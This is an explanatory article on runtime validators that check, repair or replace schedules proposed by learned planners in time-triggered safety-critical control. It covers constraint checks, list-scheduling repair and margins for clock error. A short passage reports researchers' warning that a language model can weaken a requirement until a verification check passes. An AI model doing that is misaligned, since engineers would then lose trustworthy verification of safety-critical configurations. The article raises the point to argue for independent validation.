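# Runtime validators that check and repair learned outputs before safety-critical real-time control

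## What is a runtime validator, and what does it protect?

A runtime validator is a small deterministic program that checks each of a planner's proposals before the machinery carries it out. The planner may be a neural network or a search heuristic, and nobody has proved that its proposals are valid. The validator accepts valid proposals, repairs faulty ones where it can, and otherwise substitutes a trusted plan.

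Suppose a car's brakes work over a computer network. One computer reads the wheel-speed sensors, which takes up to 10 milliseconds, and sends the readings to a second computer, where they arrive 2 milliseconds later. A braking task there uses them to set the brake force. Another processor in the car then fails, and a learned scheduler proposes a new timetable for the remaining computers. It packs the work tightly and starts the braking task at 11 milliseconds, but the sensor data doesn't arrive until 12 milliseconds.

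The software does not crash when the car runs this timetable. *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz and Bauer, 2003) describes networks in which each new message overwrites the previous one in the receiver's memory, and no signal interrupts the receiving task. In such a network, the braking task finds the previous cycle's reading at 11 milliseconds and computes a brake force from it, and it does the same in every later cycle. A validator that compares 11 with 12 finds the fault before the timetable goes into use.

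### Time-triggered control

In a time-triggered system, the clock alone starts each task and each message, whereas most software reacts to events such as an arriving message or a button press. The executor repeatedly works through a schedule table that lists the start times. The approach goes back to a research project that started in Berlin in 1979, and by 1997 a demonstration car had time-triggered brakes.

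All the computers on the network (the end systems) must share a common time, but their clocks never agree perfectly, so two of them can timestamp the same event one tick apart. The architecture that Kopetz and Bauer describe therefore divides time into alternating intervals of activity and silence. Computers may send messages only in the active intervals, each of which is longer than the remaining clock error. Every computer can then put the system's own events in the same order.

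Sending messages at fixed times makes network delays predictable. Kopetz (2013), in *Deterministic Networks*, contrasts this with sending messages in response to events, where two computers may try to send at the same moment and neither message's arrival time can be guaranteed. With fixed times, the designer has already chosen a schedule without conflicts, so the delay of every message is known in advance. Receivers can also immediately detect a failure in the sender or its link when a message does not arrive on time. In Kopetz and Bauer's brake-by-wire car, this allows the brake force of a failed wheel to be redistributed among the three healthy ones.

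To fill in a schedule table, a designer needs to know how long each task can take and which tasks depend on others. A task's worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on its running time on a given processor. The dependencies form a task graph, with an arrow from each task that produces data to each task that uses it. Each arrow is a precedence constraint, meaning that the first task must finish and its data must arrive before the second may start.

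The first figures in the braking example come from a five-task table in *Reconstruction-Based Adaptive Scheduling Using AI Inferences in Safety-Critical Systems* (Alshaer, Khalifeh and Obermaisser, 2025).

| Task | WCET | Needs data from |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (here, reading the sensors) | 10 ms | none |
| T2 (here, braking) | 15 ms | T1 |
| T3 | 20 ms | T1 |
| T4 | 25 ms | T2 |
| T5 | 30 ms | T3 |

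The longest chain runs through T1, T3 and T5 and takes 60 milliseconds. No schedule that allows for worst cases on such processors can have a makespan (the time from its start to the end of its last task) below that, however many processors the car has. Suppose one end system runs those three tasks in a row and a second runs T2 and T4. T2's message arrives at 12 milliseconds, so T2 finishes at 27 and T4 at 52. If every task has a deadline of 60 milliseconds, T2 and T4 share 8 milliseconds of slack, so T2 could start up to 8 milliseconds later, but no earlier, without breaking a constraint.

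Real tasks also repeat at different rates. *Rubus Offline Scheduler for Resource Constrained Embedded Real-Time Systems* (Mäki-Turja, Zivojevic and Mubeen) describes example vehicle software with a cruise-control task that runs every 20 milliseconds and a logging task that runs every 50. Their pattern repeats every 100 milliseconds, the least common multiple of the two periods, with five runs of the first task and two of the second. Engineers call this length the hyperperiod. A table that covers one hyperperiod also covers all later ones, as long as the system doesn't change.

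Vehicle makers have long worked this way. Rubus, a commercial tool suite, has been in industrial use since 1998, and the operating system that runs its schedules is certified to level D, the strictest level of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. The Rubus scheduler uses heuristics, much as a learned planner might, and may need several attempts. A failed attempt only delays development, and a successful one serves as the evidence that a valid schedule exists. A planner that changes the schedule while the car is moving removes this offline step, so the validator has to replace it with a check that runs within the time available during driving.

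Some time-triggered networks already contain hardware that enforces the table. The guardians in Kopetz and Bauer's design are independent units that cut off any computer trying to transmit outside its slot. Fault-injection experiments had convinced the designers that guardians were necessary, because one faulty computer sending constantly could block a shared channel. But a guardian only checks transmissions against the table, so it cannot detect an error in the table itself, such as the one in the braking example.

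### Why let a planner change the timetable?

There is a strong case for a fixed allocation of resources, because it makes it easier to argue that a system is safe. Obermaisser, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *Adaptive Time-Triggered Multi-Core Architecture*, but still want adaptation to recover from faults and save energy.

Fault recovery is the more urgent of the two. When a processor fails, the current schedule still assigns work to it. In an example from Alshaer and colleagues, one end system fails at time step 9. An emergency schedule covers the unfinished tasks until step 14, and then a new schedule divides the work among the remaining end systems.

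A new schedule can save energy because tasks often finish before their worst-case execution time (WCET). It can use the leftover time to start later tasks sooner and let processors sleep. (Papers in this field often call an early completion a "slack event", a narrower use of "slack" than the one above.) *Adaptive Scheduling for Time-Triggered Network-on-Chip-Based Multi-Core Architecture Using Genetic Algorithm* (Muoka, Onwuchekwa and Obermaisser, 2022) found that idle time averaged 23% of the schedule's length for small schedules of ten tasks. A system may also change mode, for example from full performance to low power, and then a different schedule suits it better even though nothing has broken.

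The traditional approach is to compute a schedule for every foreseeable case in advance, store them all, and switch between them, so that every switch leads to a schedule someone has already verified. But if each of n events may or may not happen, there are 2ⁿ combinations to cover. Muoka and colleagues needed 1,024 schedules for ten events, and twenty events would need more than a million. Early completion also has to be treated as several events, since finishing 20% early and finishing 50% early call for different schedules.

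Muoka's group cut the number of schedules by merging identical ones and allowing each new schedule to differ from its parent only within a limited time after the event. With their longest limit, 50 time units, the savings ranged from 22% to 56%, which still left at least 446 schedules for ten events. Shorter limits often saved far more. In one case with 100 tasks, only 56 schedules remained, but the system could rearrange its work for just 10 time units after each event. A shorter limit therefore saves memory, which embedded computers tend to be short of, but leaves the system less able to adapt.

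A car with a failed processor needs a new schedule within milliseconds, and a conventional search is also too slow to compute one in that time. The same group's genetic algorithm, running on a computing cluster, took about 31 seconds to schedule 100 tasks with its quick settings and more than five minutes with its thorough ones.

This is why researchers are interested in learned schedulers. Lua, Onwuchekwa and Obermaisser (2022), in *AI-Based Scheduling for Adaptive Time-Triggered Networks*, proposed using neural networks to overcome the limits of a small set of stored schedules. Islam and Bin Muslim, in *AI-based Dynamic Schedule Calculation in Time Sensitive Networks using GCN-TD3*, applied learning to industrial networks whose traffic keeps changing. A trained network produces schedules quickly, but it learns from a collection of precomputed schedules that has the same gaps as the stored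 set. Alshaer, Khalifeh and Obermaisser (2025), in *Adaptive Approach to Enhance Machine Learning Scheduling Algorithms During Runtime*, note that training covers only a subset of the possible situations, so errors in operation can never be ruled out. These errors include messages that collide on a network link, tasks that wait for each other forever, and schedules with missing pieces.

### What the planner hands over

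How a validator works depends a good deal on the form of the proposal. Five forms matter here.

- Priorities and placements. The planner ranks the tasks and names an end system for each, but gives no start times. The scheduler of Alshaer and colleagues works like this. A further step, reconstruction, has to build the timetable.
- A complete timetable, or the next stretch of one. Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, use a learned scheduler that repeatedly proposes which chip should run which piece of work over a short future interval, and in what order.
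- A single discrete output, meaning one choice from a finite list at each step. A controller that decides which of two machines may enter a shared area next produces outputs of this kind.
- A continuous command, such as an acceleration or a steering angle.
- A path, which is a whole movement planned some way ahead, such as the trajectory a driverless car intends to follow over the next few seconds.

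Timetables are the easiest of these to judge. The validator can check whether a braking task starts too early by doing arithmetic on numbers it already has, provided those numbers are right. A command to a moving machine is harder to judge because its safety depends on what happens next in the physical world. A steering angle that is safe on a dry road can be dangerous on ice, so the validator needs a model of the vehicle and its surroundings as well as a list of rules.

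### Accept, repair or replace

The validator cannot accept the proposal in the braking example, but it can repair it by moving the braking task from 11 to 12 milliseconds and shifting T4 back to make room. T4 then ends at 52, well before its deadline of 60. If a fuller schedule had pushed T4 past 60, the validator would have dropped the proposal and given the executor the fallback. For a timetable, the fallback is a reference schedule proved offline to meet every hard deadline. It must also fit the current hardware, so in this car it cannot send work to the failed processor.

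Not every system has all three responses. The validator of Blanco and colleagues either accepts the proposed stretch or runs the corresponding stretch of the reference schedule, without attempting repairs. Running the reference schedule discards the less urgent work that the planner had fitted in. The method of Alshaer and colleagues instead builds a schedule from whatever priorities it receives, resolving conflicts along the way. For continuous commands, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes both a switch to a backup controller and a filter that changes the command as little as safety allows.

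These validators all protect a short list of hard requirements. Blanco and colleagues distinguish hard deadlines, which come first and which every admitted task must meet, from soft deadlines, which only make the service worse when missed. A validator does not make a plan good. It accepts a wasteful timetable that breaks no rule, and if a planner's proposals always fail, the system runs on its fallback as if it had no planner.

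This narrow job also makes the arrangement attractive to certifiers. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of one in a billion, usually per flight hour. Testing a learned controller in flight for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. The validator is easier to verify because it has no performance goals. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying it does not get harder as the planner grows more complex, and need not start over when engineers change the planner. They also caution that the validator should add to confidence in the planner that engineers already have, not replace it.

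A monitor that only raises an alarm offers much less protection. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and then ordered the pilot to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. A collision-avoidance system installed less than two years earlier then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

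The warnings were correct and timely, but they failed because they relied on someone else to act. When control decisions are made in milliseconds, no one can respond fast enough. Every command must therefore pass through the validator before it reaches the executor, and the validator needs a safe command to send when it blocks a proposal. The F-16 also shows that the mechanism depends little on the kind of planner it guards, since the planner in this case was a human pilot.

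Commercial driving systems have similar components, though not all of them fit the definition. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories produced by the company's generative model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and that the layer itself is AI-based, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. It does a validator's job, but the argument that relies on a checker being small and deterministic does not apply to it. NVIDIA describes a more conventional split for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which a learned system does the core driving and a classical safety system runs in parallel.

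### Origins

The idea of a runtime validator is older than learned planners. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets a complex controller run a machine until a simple, trusted one has to take over. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis, which automatically computes the correcting component from a formal safety rule. Reinforcement learning researchers soon adopted shields to keep a system safe while it learns. Learned scheduling for time-triggered systems came later, in work such as Lua and colleagues' 2022 paper. The early papers included a step that turned a network's output into a usable timetable, but treated it as secondary. Alshaer and colleagues devoted a paper to that step only in 2025. In October 2026 Blanco and colleagues added a proof that their check preserves every hard deadline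 whatever the learned scheduler proposes.

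## What does the validator check?

To check a timetable, the validator needs only the placements and start times from the planner. It takes everything else, including the worst-case execution times, the task graph and the message routes, from its own trusted copies. Otherwise, a planner that underestimated a task's running time could get an impossible timetable accepted.

Take the five tasks from the braking example again, now spread over three computers. T1 runs on computer A, T3 and T5 run on B, and T2 and T4 run on C. T1 must send one message to B and another to C. Each message takes 2 ms, and both use the same network link. Data passes between tasks on the same computer at no cost. The longest chain now includes a message and needs at least 62 ms, so every task has a deadline of 70 ms instead of the earlier 60. The planner proposes this timetable:

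| Entry | Where | Start (ms) | End (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A | 0 | 10 |
| Message from T1 to T2 | shared link | 10 | 12 |
| Message from T1 to T3 | shared link | 10 | 12 |
| T2 | C | 8 | 23 |
| T3 | B | 12 | 32 |
| T4 | C | 23 | 48 |
| T5 | B | 32 | 62 |

### The schedule constraints

Let s(v) be the start time of task v, m(v) the processor that runs it, and C(v, m) its WCET on processor m. The task then ends no later than

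f(v) = s(v) + C(v, m(v)).

Each task needs a processor that can execute it. Blanco and colleagues set the WCET to infinity wherever a task cannot run, which turns this rule into an inequality:

C(v, m(v)) < ∞.

A processor may be unsuitable because it lacks the right hardware or because it has failed. All five placements in the example pass.

A processor can run only one task at a time. For any two tasks u and v on the same processor, one must end before the other starts:

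f(u) ≤ s(v) or f(v) ≤ s(u).

Computer C passes because T2 ends at 23 ms, exactly when T4 starts. Real processors also need time to switch between tasks. In *Towards Virtual Networking for a Time-Triggered Hypervisor*, Ruh, Craciunas and Korecky (2026) include this overhead in their model and also let a schedule split a task into segments. The rule then applies to each segment, and the segments together must cover the task's WCET.

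Precedence is simple when both tasks run on the same computer. If u must come before v, then

s(v) ≥ f(u).

Between computers, a message k has to carry the data. It cannot leave before u ends, and v cannot start before it arrives:

departure(k) ≥ f(u) and s(v) ≥ arrival(k).

T2 fails this check because it starts at 8 ms, before T1 has produced the data, and its message doesn't arrive until 12 ms. T3 passes because it starts at 12 ms, when its own message is due.

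Blanco and colleagues add the time for writing and reading data to each task's worst-case execution time (WCET) instead of using separate message times. A task can sometimes save time by reusing data that is still on the chip, but their check does not include this saving because another task may run in between.

Most messages cross several links, and a switch usually has to receive a frame (a single packet of data) completely before it can forward it. Let b(k, ℓ) be the time when frame k starts to cross link ℓ, L(k, ℓ) the time it occupies the link, and p(ℓ) the delay along the cable. If ℓ′ is the next link on the route, then

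b(k, ℓ′) ≥ b(k, ℓ) + L(k, ℓ) + p(ℓ).

Apart from a margin for clock error, this inequality comes from Craciunas, Serna Oliver and colleagues (2016), in *Scheduling Real-Time Communication in IEEE 802.1Qbv Time Sensitive Networks*. Under this standard, each queue in an Ethernet switch has a gate that opens and closes at scheduled times. Craciunas and colleagues apply the inequality separately to each frame of a multi-frame message, so a switch can forward the first frame while later ones are still arriving.

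Only one frame can occupy a link at a time. For any two frames j and k on link ℓ,

b(j, ℓ) + L(j, ℓ) ≤ b(k, ℓ) or b(k, ℓ) + L(k, ℓ) ≤ b(j, ℓ).

The two directions of a cable count as separate links. Both of T1's messages occupy the shared link from 10 to 12 ms, so the check finds a collision. On longer routes, it has to cover every link. In an example network from Alshaer and colleagues, messages from end system 1 to end system 5 pass through routers R1, R2 and R3, while messages from end system 3 to end system 5 pass only through R2 and R3. Messages from the two senders can therefore collide between R2 and R3.

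Finally, each task has a release time r(v), before which it cannot start, and a deadline d(v):

s(v) ≥ r(v) and f(v) ≤ d(v).

For a repeating task, both move forward by one period with each run. Craciunas and colleagues set similar limits for messages. Each transmission must fit within its period, and the time from the first frame's departure to the last frame's arrival must not exceed a maximum. The last task in the example ends at 62 ms, so every deadline check passes.

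The proposal therefore fails two checks, T2's precedence and the exclusive use of the link. T4 passes only because the validator compares it with T2's impossible end time, and T3's pass is unreliable because it depends on a message slot that the other message also occupies. A repair has to correct the two faulty entries and recalculate the later times.

### Checks on the proposal itself

The validator must also check that the proposed timetable is complete. Each required run of each task must appear exactly once, and each message must have a slot on every link of its route. Without these checks, the validator would accept an empty timetable, which satisfies every inequality above because it contains nothing that could overlap or finish late.

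The validator needs no separate test for tasks that wait for each other forever. If T2 and T4 each had to wait for the other to end, a valid timetable would need s(T4) ≥ f(T2) and s(T2) ≥ f(T4). No start times satisfy both, because tasks take time to run.

The proposal must also be well formed, with processors and links that exist and start times that the hardware can represent. Debnath, Pop and colleagues (2026), in *Making Time-Sensitive Networking Deployable*, point out that switches may be unable to store or execute a mathematically valid schedule. Each switch port supports a limited number of queues and gate changes and has limited buffer memory. They recommend giving these limits to the scheduling program as inputs instead of checking them afterwards. With an untrusted planner it makes sense to do both, since a learned planner may violate a limit it was given.

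A proposal can also be out of date. If computer B fails while the planner is working, the finished timetable may satisfy every inequality but still assign tasks to B. A simple protection is to number each snapshot of the system's state and have the planner return that number with its proposal. The validator rejects the proposal if the number is old. The new timetable also cannot move the start times of tasks that have already started, or use their processors before they finish.

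The validator must also allow for planning time. If the planner's snapshot dates from time t₀, and planning, checking and loading together take at most τ, then every new entry must satisfy s(v) ≥ t₀ + τ. For example, if the snapshot dates from 100 ms and τ is 3 ms, an entry at 102 ms fails the check because the plan may not be loaded until 103 ms. Blanco and colleagues include such a bound in their timing model, covering the time to generate and check the schedule, dispatch the work and cancel less urgent jobs.

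Even a valid new timetable can cause problems during the changeover. Debnath and colleagues describe switches that adopt new settings at different moments while frames from the old timetable are still queued. Those frames may take slots now assigned to other messages, or a switch may drop them. The validator therefore has to check the changeover as well as the new timetable. After loading the timetable, the network controller must confirm that every device has accepted its part.

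### The checking procedure

Let N be the number of entries in the timetable, with one entry for each run of a task and one for each link that a frame crosses. Let E be the number of precedence constraints, counted separately for each run. The validator can check the proposal in five steps.

1. Confirm that the proposal is complete, well formed, current and on time. Look up each duration and calculate each end time.
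2. Check each task's processor, release time and deadline.
3. Group the entries by processor or link, and sort each group by start time.
4. Compare each entry with the next one in its group. The first must end before the second starts. Compare the last entry with the first entry of the next cycle as well.
5. Visit each precedence constraint. Follow the message, if there is one, from the sender's end time across each link to the receiver's start time.

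In the example, step 4 finds two overlapping entries on the link. Both start at 10 ms, and the first ends at 12 ms. Step 5 finds that T2 starts at 8 ms, before its message arrives at 12 ms.

The validator only needs to compare neighbouring entries because the entries are in order. If each entry ends before the next begins, it also ends before all later entries begin. A link with 1,000 entries needs 999 comparisons within the cycle, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500.

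Sorting takes time proportional to N log N, and the other steps take time proportional to N + E, so the whole check takes time proportional to N log N + E. If the planner delivers its entries already sorted, the validator can confirm the order in a single pass, and the total drops to N + E. The sorting method matters in a real-time system because some methods that are fast on average become much slower on certain inputs. Merge sort stays within the N log N bound on every input. With limits on N and E, engineers can calculate a worst-case execution time for the validator, though they still have to prove that its code carries out the steps correctly.

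N can be much larger than the number of tasks and messages, because the timetable covers a whole hyperperiod, the time the full pattern takes to repeat. One of Craciunas and colleagues' test sets has message periods of 5, 10, 200 and 500 ms, so its hyperperiod can be 1,000 ms. A message with a 5 ms period appears 200 times in that span. Each message in their tests consists of two to eight frames, so one message can add as many as 1,600 entries on every link it crosses.

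The checker can be separate from the program that made the schedule. *TSN*, by Morais, Silva and colleagues, presents one such tool, which evaluates the schedules and log files produced by a generator called TSNsched.

### Why finding a schedule is harder

Suppose three jobs, each 6 time units long, must run on two processors within 10 time units. Two jobs on the same processor take 12 units, so each processor can finish only one job in time. The third job will miss the deadline, even though the total work is 18 units and the processors offer 20.

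The jobs would fit if one processor could pause a job halfway and the other could finish it. The second processor could run the first half of job 2 from 0 to 3 and then job 3 from 3 to 9, while the first ran job 1 from 0 to 6 and then finished job 2 from 6 to 9. Many systems cannot do this. Blanco and colleagues note that some AI accelerators cannot save a half-finished computation, or can do so only with prohibitive overhead.

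Comparing total work with total capacity is therefore not enough. A scheduler also has to consider which jobs go together, and this quickly becomes difficult when the jobs have different lengths. Forty jobs can go on two processors in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. If the deadline equals half the total work, the jobs fit on two processors only if they split into two groups of equal total length. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed split is easy to check by adding up the two groups, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would give fast methods for all problems whose answers are quick to check, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

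A scheduler that could handle every task graph and network would also have to handle this simple case, so the general problem is at least as hard, which is what "NP-hard" means. Many practical cases are still manageable. Craciunas and colleagues used a general constraint solver that added one message flow at a time and backtracked when a flow couldn't be scheduled. They allowed it up to five hours per run on networks of at most seven end systems and five switches. Debnath and colleagues cite specialised heuristics that scheduled networks with 2,000 nodes and more than 10,000 flows within an hour. An hour is far too long for a car with a failed processor. A heuristic's failure to find a schedule also doesn't prove that none exists.

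Checking a complete timetable takes little computation only because every time is fixed in advance. When network traffic has no fixed sending times, the checker must calculate the longest delay that any arrival pattern could cause. According to *DeepNC* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one such calculation usually takes seconds, but an automated search may need tens of thousands, which can take more than 90% of the total configuration time. *DeepNC* uses a neural network to predict the delays and filter out poor candidates first, which cut the number of formal calculations by 93% on average. The remaining candidates must still pass the formal check.

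When a planner proposes a partial timetable, covering only the next stretch of work, the validator must also check whether the remaining work can still meet its deadlines. This is a scheduling problem, and Blanco and colleagues consider it impractical to solve exactly at runtime. They use a quicker test that compares the proposal with the reference schedule and may reject some safe proposals.

### Margins for clock error, late release and lost frames

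The example assumes perfect clocks, punctual tasks and a network that never loses a message. Real schedules need margins for all three.

Clock error matters because a switch whose clock runs ahead may open its gate before a frame has arrived. Let δ be the largest possible difference between two synchronised clocks. Craciunas and colleagues add it to the inequality for consecutive links:

b(k, ℓ′) ≥ b(k, ℓ) + L(k, ℓ) + p(ℓ) + δ.

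A full-size Ethernet frame takes 12.336 microseconds to send over a link at 1 gigabit per second. With a clock error δ of 1 microsecond, the next switch must wait at least 13.336 microseconds from the start of transmission, plus the cable delay, before forwarding it. If the network can temporarily lose synchronisation, δ must also cover the drift during that time.

A frame may also be ready later than planned. If it is normally ready at time r but can be up to J late, *Multicast-partitioning in Time-triggered Stream Planning for Time-Sensitive Networks* (2025) requires its slot to start no earlier than r + J.

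A lost frame can disrupt the schedule because a gate controls when a queue may send, but not which frame leaves. Suppose frame X should leave a queue before frame Y. If the network loses X, Y moves to the front and leaves in X's slot, too early for the rest of its route. Craciunas and colleagues prevent this by isolating the frames. X and Y must either use different queues, or Y must reach the queue only after X's scheduled departure time plus δ.

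An extra frame can do more lasting damage. *Impact of Packet Loss and Timing Errors on Scheduled Periodic Traffic* (Eppler, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) describes a queue with exactly as many slots as expected frames. An unplanned frame takes one of the slots and pushes every later frame back by one, and the queue never catches up. In the paper's simulations, a single slightly delayed frame could cause losses on several links. Longer slots reduced or prevented the problem, so a validator could require a minimum amount of spare time in each slot.

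In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) tested how large such margins need to be. They used UPPAAL, a model checker that explores every possible behaviour of a timed model. They modelled a network with two senders, a switch and a receiver, measuring time in ticks. They derived three schedules from the constraints of Craciunas and colleagues and tested 29 configurations with different clock errors, delays, losses and amounts of ordinary traffic.

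| Condition | All deadlines met? | Estimated chance of a miss within 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Clock error up to 2 ticks | yes | 0 |
| Clock error of 3 ticks | no | 3.2% |
| Release up to 11 ticks late | no | 85% |
| Frames not isolated, perfect clocks | no | 50% within one cycle |
| Frames isolated in time, up to 3 losses | yes | not estimated |
| Ordinary traffic, guard band of 8 ticks | yes | 0 |
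| Ordinary traffic, guard band of 7 ticks | no | about 0.2% |

A small increase in clock error can greatly increase the worst delay, because a frame that misses its gate has to wait for the next cycle. The worst delay was 48 ticks with a clock error of 2 ticks, and 133 ticks with an error of 3.

The guard band is a period before each scheduled slot in which ordinary traffic may not start, so that a long frame cannot run into the slot. It had to be as long as the longest ordinary frame, which took 8 ticks. With a 7-tick guard band, only 3 of 2,000 simulated runs failed, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the fault, which the exhaustive search found in half a second.

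The result also depended on how the model represented clock error. The 2-tick limit applies if each device's clock has a single offset that affects all its events. When the model instead gave each event an independent error, it reported failures even with perfect clocks. A validator's margins therefore depend on a clock model that engineers have to justify separately. The study covers one small network with whole-tick offsets and fixed transmission times, so its numbers don't apply to other networks.

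### Configurations written by language models

Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the UPPAAL model for this study from the 2016 paper and the user's instructions. Claude predicted that one of the 64 combinations of clock offsets would miss a deadline at an error of 3 ticks, but UPPAAL found two. Comparing results also exposed three defects in Claude's second, probabilistic version of the model.

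Dolog and colleagues were impressed with Claude's work overall, but they warn that a language model can build the wrong model or weaken a requirement until the check passes. This is a good reason to prevent the planner from changing the runtime validator's rules.

Debnath, Pop and colleagues similarly find that, for network settings in general, engineers must use traditional tools to verify configurations generated by language models before deploying them.

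Part of their evidence comes from *TSNBench* (Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 language models on time-sensitive networking. The models answered 67% to 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly but did much worse at calculating worst-case delays. On the harder of two types of network traffic control, the best model, GPT-5, was wrong by 150 microseconds on average, a large error where a deadline may be 1,000 microseconds. Providing the equations reduced the error for only two of nine models. On the easier type, where a single formula gives the answer, GPT-5 and o3 made no errors once they had the formula.

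These models are no longer current, and the benchmark did not ask them to write gate schedules, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often a current planner would fail, but the case for verification doesn't depend on them.

Industry has no standard way to do this verification for a whole network. Debnath, Pop and colleagues found that existing certification programmes test individual devices and that no single party is responsible for verifying the complete configuration.

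## How is an invalid schedule rebuilt into one that can run?

The proposed timetable for the five tasks failed two checks. T2 started before its data arrived, and two messages occupied the shared link from 10 to 12 ms. Reconstruction discards the start times and builds a new timetable from the rest of the proposal. This is safer than correcting the entries one at a time, because each correction can cause a new fault. For example, if the validator delays T3's message to 12 ms, T3 starts before its data arrives, and if it then delays T3 as well, T3 overlaps with T5.

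### List scheduling

The usual method is list scheduling, which places one task at a time. It uses the planner's output as preferences about which task should go first and where it should run, and calculates the times separately.

1. List the tasks that have no predecessors. These tasks are ready.
2. Take the ready task with the highest priority and assign it to the computer the planner chose.
3. For each message the task needs from another computer, reserve the earliest free time on every link of the route, beginning no earlier than the sender's end time.
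4. Start the task at the earliest time when all its data has arrived and its computer is free for long enough.
5. Take the task off the list and add any successor whose predecessors all have a place now. Repeat from step 2 until every task has a place.

This procedure works directly on the output of a planner that supplies only priorities and placements. If the planner supplies a complete timetable instead, the validator can rank the tasks by their proposed start times. In the example, this gives the order T1, T2, T3, T4, T5 and leaves the placements unchanged.

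| Ready tasks | Task placed | Message slot (ms) | Task runs (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | T1 on A | none | 0–10 |
| T2, T3 | T2 on C | 10–12 | 12–27 |
| T3, T4 | T3 on B | 12–14 | 14–34 |
| T4, T5 | T4 on C | none | 27–52 |
| T5 | T5 on B | none | 34–64 |

T2's message goes first, so T3's message waits 2 ms for the link. T5 therefore ends at 64 ms instead of the planned 62 ms. This still meets the 70 ms deadline, and the executor can run this timetable.

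The rebuilt schedule has the correct task order and no message collisions, however bad the priorities are. The procedure places a task only once all its predecessors have end times, and starts it after the last of their data arrives. It assigns a message only to a link that is free for the whole transmission, and a task only to a processor that is free for the task's whole run. It always places every task, because the task graph has no cycles and so at least one of the remaining tasks is always ready. Even if a faulty neural network ranks T5 above every other task, T5 stays off the ready list until T3 has been placed, and T3 stays off it until T1 has been placed.

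For this argument to hold, the validator must use its own copy of the task graph and reserve the full worst-case execution time (WCET) of each task, plus the margins for clock error and late frames. It must move any task placed on a failed or unsuitable computer. It also needs a fixed rule for ties and for missing or non-numeric priorities.

The repair doesn't ensure that tasks meet their deadlines. Steps 3 and 4 always find a free time because they can search as far ahead as necessary, but that time may be after the deadline. In a repeating table, a schedule that is too long also runs into the next cycle. The validator must therefore check the rebuilt schedule against the deadlines. Repeating the other checks also makes sense, since they take little time and may catch a programming error in the repair.

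The procedure places each task once, and for each message it searches a list of reservations no longer than the number of messages on that link. The work therefore grows polynomially with the size of the task graph, and engineers can calculate its worst-case time.

### Meeting a tighter deadline

If the deadline in the example were 62 ms, the repaired timetable would be 2 ms too long. The remedy is to send T3's message first, because T3 has more work waiting behind it than T2. The *bottom level* of a task measures this. It is the longest chain of execution times from the start of the task to the end of the graph:

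b(v) = w(v) + max b(u), taken over all direct successors u of v,

where w(v) is the execution time of task v. A task without successors has a bottom level equal to its own execution time. That makes 25 for T4 and 30 for T5. T2 gets 15 + 25 = 40, T3 gets 20 + 30 = 50, and T1 gets 10 + 50 = 60.

With these values as priorities, T3 is scheduled before T2. Its message uses the link from 10 to 12 ms, T3 runs until 32 ms, and T5 ends at 62 ms. T2 and T4 finish 2 ms later than before, which does no harm.

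Meeting a deadline of 61 ms requires moving tasks between computers. T1, T3 and T5 together need 60 ms, so adding a 2 ms message between any of them would miss the deadline, and all three must run on the same computer. If T1 stays on computer A, T3 and T5 must move there. No schedule can meet a deadline of 59 ms.

| Deadline (ms) | Repair | T4 ends (ms) | T5 ends (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | keep the planner's order | 52 | 64 |
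| 62 | send T3's message first | 54 | 62 |
| 61 | move T3 and T5 to computer A | 52 | 60 |
| 59 | none exists | – | – |

Bottom levels can also show early that an attempt will miss the deadline, so the validator can stop sooner. If all tasks share one deadline, a task's start time plus its bottom level is the earliest time by which everything that depends on it can finish. In the planner's order, T3 starts at 14 ms and has a bottom level of 50 ms, which gives 64 ms. With a deadline of 62 ms, the validator can abandon the attempt before it places T4 and T5. With a deadline of 59 ms, it can stop before placing anything, because T1 has a bottom level of 60 ms.

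In a larger system, the validator can't try every alternative. Even five tasks on three computers allow 243 placements and six valid orders, or 1,458 combinations, and the general scheduling problem is NP-hard. A practical validator therefore tries a fixed number of repairs, such as ordering the tasks by the planner's priorities and then by their bottom levels. If none meets the deadlines, it uses the reference schedule.

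### Learned priorities

Obermaisser's group at the University of Siegen built its learned schedulers around this method. In their 2022 scheduler, Lua and colleagues used a neural network to predict only the order of the jobs, because they considered a network that outputs whole schedules impossible to certify. They contrast this with an earlier reinforcement-learning scheduler for time-triggered Ethernet, which chose transmission times and paths and needed a separate gate to filter out invalid choices.

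The network learned from a genetic algorithm, a slow search that improves a population of schedules over many generations. The researchers generated 20,000 random problems for each of four sizes, from 10 to 100 jobs. For every pair of jobs, the network learned to predict which one the genetic algorithm had ranked higher, which takes 4,950 predictions for a problem with 100 jobs. These predictions can contradict each other, for example by putting X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X. Contradictions can make the schedule longer, but list scheduling still produces a valid order from any ranking.

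On 4,000 test problems of each size, the genetic algorithm produced the shortest schedules on average at every size. List scheduling with bottom levels beat the neural network at 10 and 40 jobs, but the neural network beat it at 70 and 100. For 100 jobs on a computing cluster, the genetic algorithm took 4,500 seconds, the neural network 1.47 and plain list scheduling about 1.1. A car with a failed processor can't wait even a second for a new schedule.

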